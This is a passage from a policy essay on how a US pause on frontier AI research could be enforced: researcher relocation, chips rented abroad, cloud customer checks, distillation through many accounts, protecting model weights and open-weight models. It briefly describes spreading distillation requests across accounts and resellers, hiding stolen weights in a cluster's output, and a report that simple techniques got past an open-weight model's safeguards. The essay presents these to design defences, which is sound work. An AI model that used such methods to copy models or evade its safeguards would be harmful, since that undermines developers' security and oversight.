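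It is also unclear what China would gain by moving slightly ahead. Bauschard agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei has not explained how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Parrack adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. These arguments are less reassuring if AI can rapidly improve itself, because a lead of a few months could then grow very large.

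Continuing research at full speed is also dangerous. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined government, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing research while rapidly improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. Companies would have to use the time well, and a 2024 RAND study that Parrack cites suggests they would probably need government help.

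China might also choose to slow down, though there is little sign of it so far. When US officials raised distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. In September, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could give the two governments a way to discuss a pause.

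### People, companies and rented chips

American restrictions on stem cell research are a partial precedent for researchers moving abroad. In August 2001, President Bush limited federal funding for work on human embryonic stem cells. Roger Pedersen, a leading California researcher, moved to Cambridge, England, that year. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later estimated that American output in the field fell 35 to 40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, partly through work with foreign collaborators. Scientists could still do the research in the United States with private money. A complete ban on a type of AI research would remove that option, giving researchers more reason to leave.

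A small company can move quickly. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore in 2025. A frontier developer would have much more trouble moving, because most of its chips are in American data centers and new sites take years to build. Exporting the chips could require a license, which the US government could refuse.

It could still rent chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server had eight chips, the total would be about 2,400, slightly more than the number at the hidden site that could pass the draft treaty's main training limit in about 15 days.

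A pause order should apply if any one of the company, the people or the chips is American. Otherwise, a developer in California could avoid it by using servers in Malaysia, or by setting up a Canadian subsidiary that uses servers in Texas. The US has restricted Americans' work abroad before. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted Americans from helping to make advanced chips in China, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers. But the order would not cover a foreign researcher who went home to work for a foreign company on foreign chips.

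### Rules for cloud and AI providers

Cloud providers could check who is renting large numbers of chips and why. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that they verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners' large training runs. A pause would need similar checks on domestic customers, because a domestic start-up could also rent chips for restricted research. The threshold for these checks would be hard to set. A training run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 hours on one H100 at 40% utilization, or about three days on 100 chips, and many ordinary businesses rent that much. A provider could ask all of them to declare their purpose, but inspect only the largest users and those whose activity did not match their declarations.

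Companies that sell access to models could also limit research by customers outside the pause. A rule could require them to check the identity of anyone running large numbers of coding agents, and forbid them to sell access to unpaused AI developers for work on new models. Paused companies would have a financial reason to enforce the rule leniently, because they would need customers for the chips they had taken out of research, and an unpaused AI developer might be one of the largest.

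Distillation would be harder to stop than a large research contract. A company that wanted 5 billion tokens of answers over six months could spread its requests across 1,000 accounts. Each account would then need only about 28,000 tokens a day, which a programmer with a coding agent can easily exceed. At an illustrative price of $50 per million tokens, the answers would cost $250,000.

Chinese companies already use many accounts and intermediaries, including resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and comparing records across model providers, cloud companies and resellers. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. That would make the copied data less valuable, but an honest customer flagged by mistake could receive faulty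 code. During a pause, it would be safer to limit a suspicious account until the customer proves its identity.

Protecting the weights matters more than stopping any one distiller, because a thief who copied an unreleased model could erase much of the lead in a day. One defense is to limit how much data can leave a cluster. A cluster that writes 400,000 tokens a second sends out about 1.6 megabytes of text a second. If a thief could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic, copying a 1.1-terabyte model would take more than two years. A larger cluster sends out more text and would need a tighter limit.

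### Models that people have already downloaded

No government can recall an open-weight model, because thousands of people may have copies that work without an internet connection. A pause also could not depend on such a model refusing to do AI research. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests.

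A government could reach many users of open-weight models through the companies that host them, since the largest models need expensive servers. It could require hosts to apply the same customer checks as the developers of closed models. It could also forbid further training of downloaded models above a set amount of compute. It could enforce this limit at large data centers but not on a private server in an office. Foreign hosts could ignore both rules.

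Banning new American open-weight releases would achieve little by itself. The American model Ergo is about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, so researchers who lost access to future American models could use stronger Chinese ones. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and declined to impose one. An agreement with China to withhold the weights of future models would do more, but would not affect models already released.

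The remaining option is to prepare for what these models can do. Fasano and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 gave the public a strong ability to build cyberattacks about five months after Anthropic announced the first model with that ability. In the meantime, selected defenders used Anthropic's model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind, they will match December 2026's best public models between March and July 2027, even if every American developer has stopped by then.
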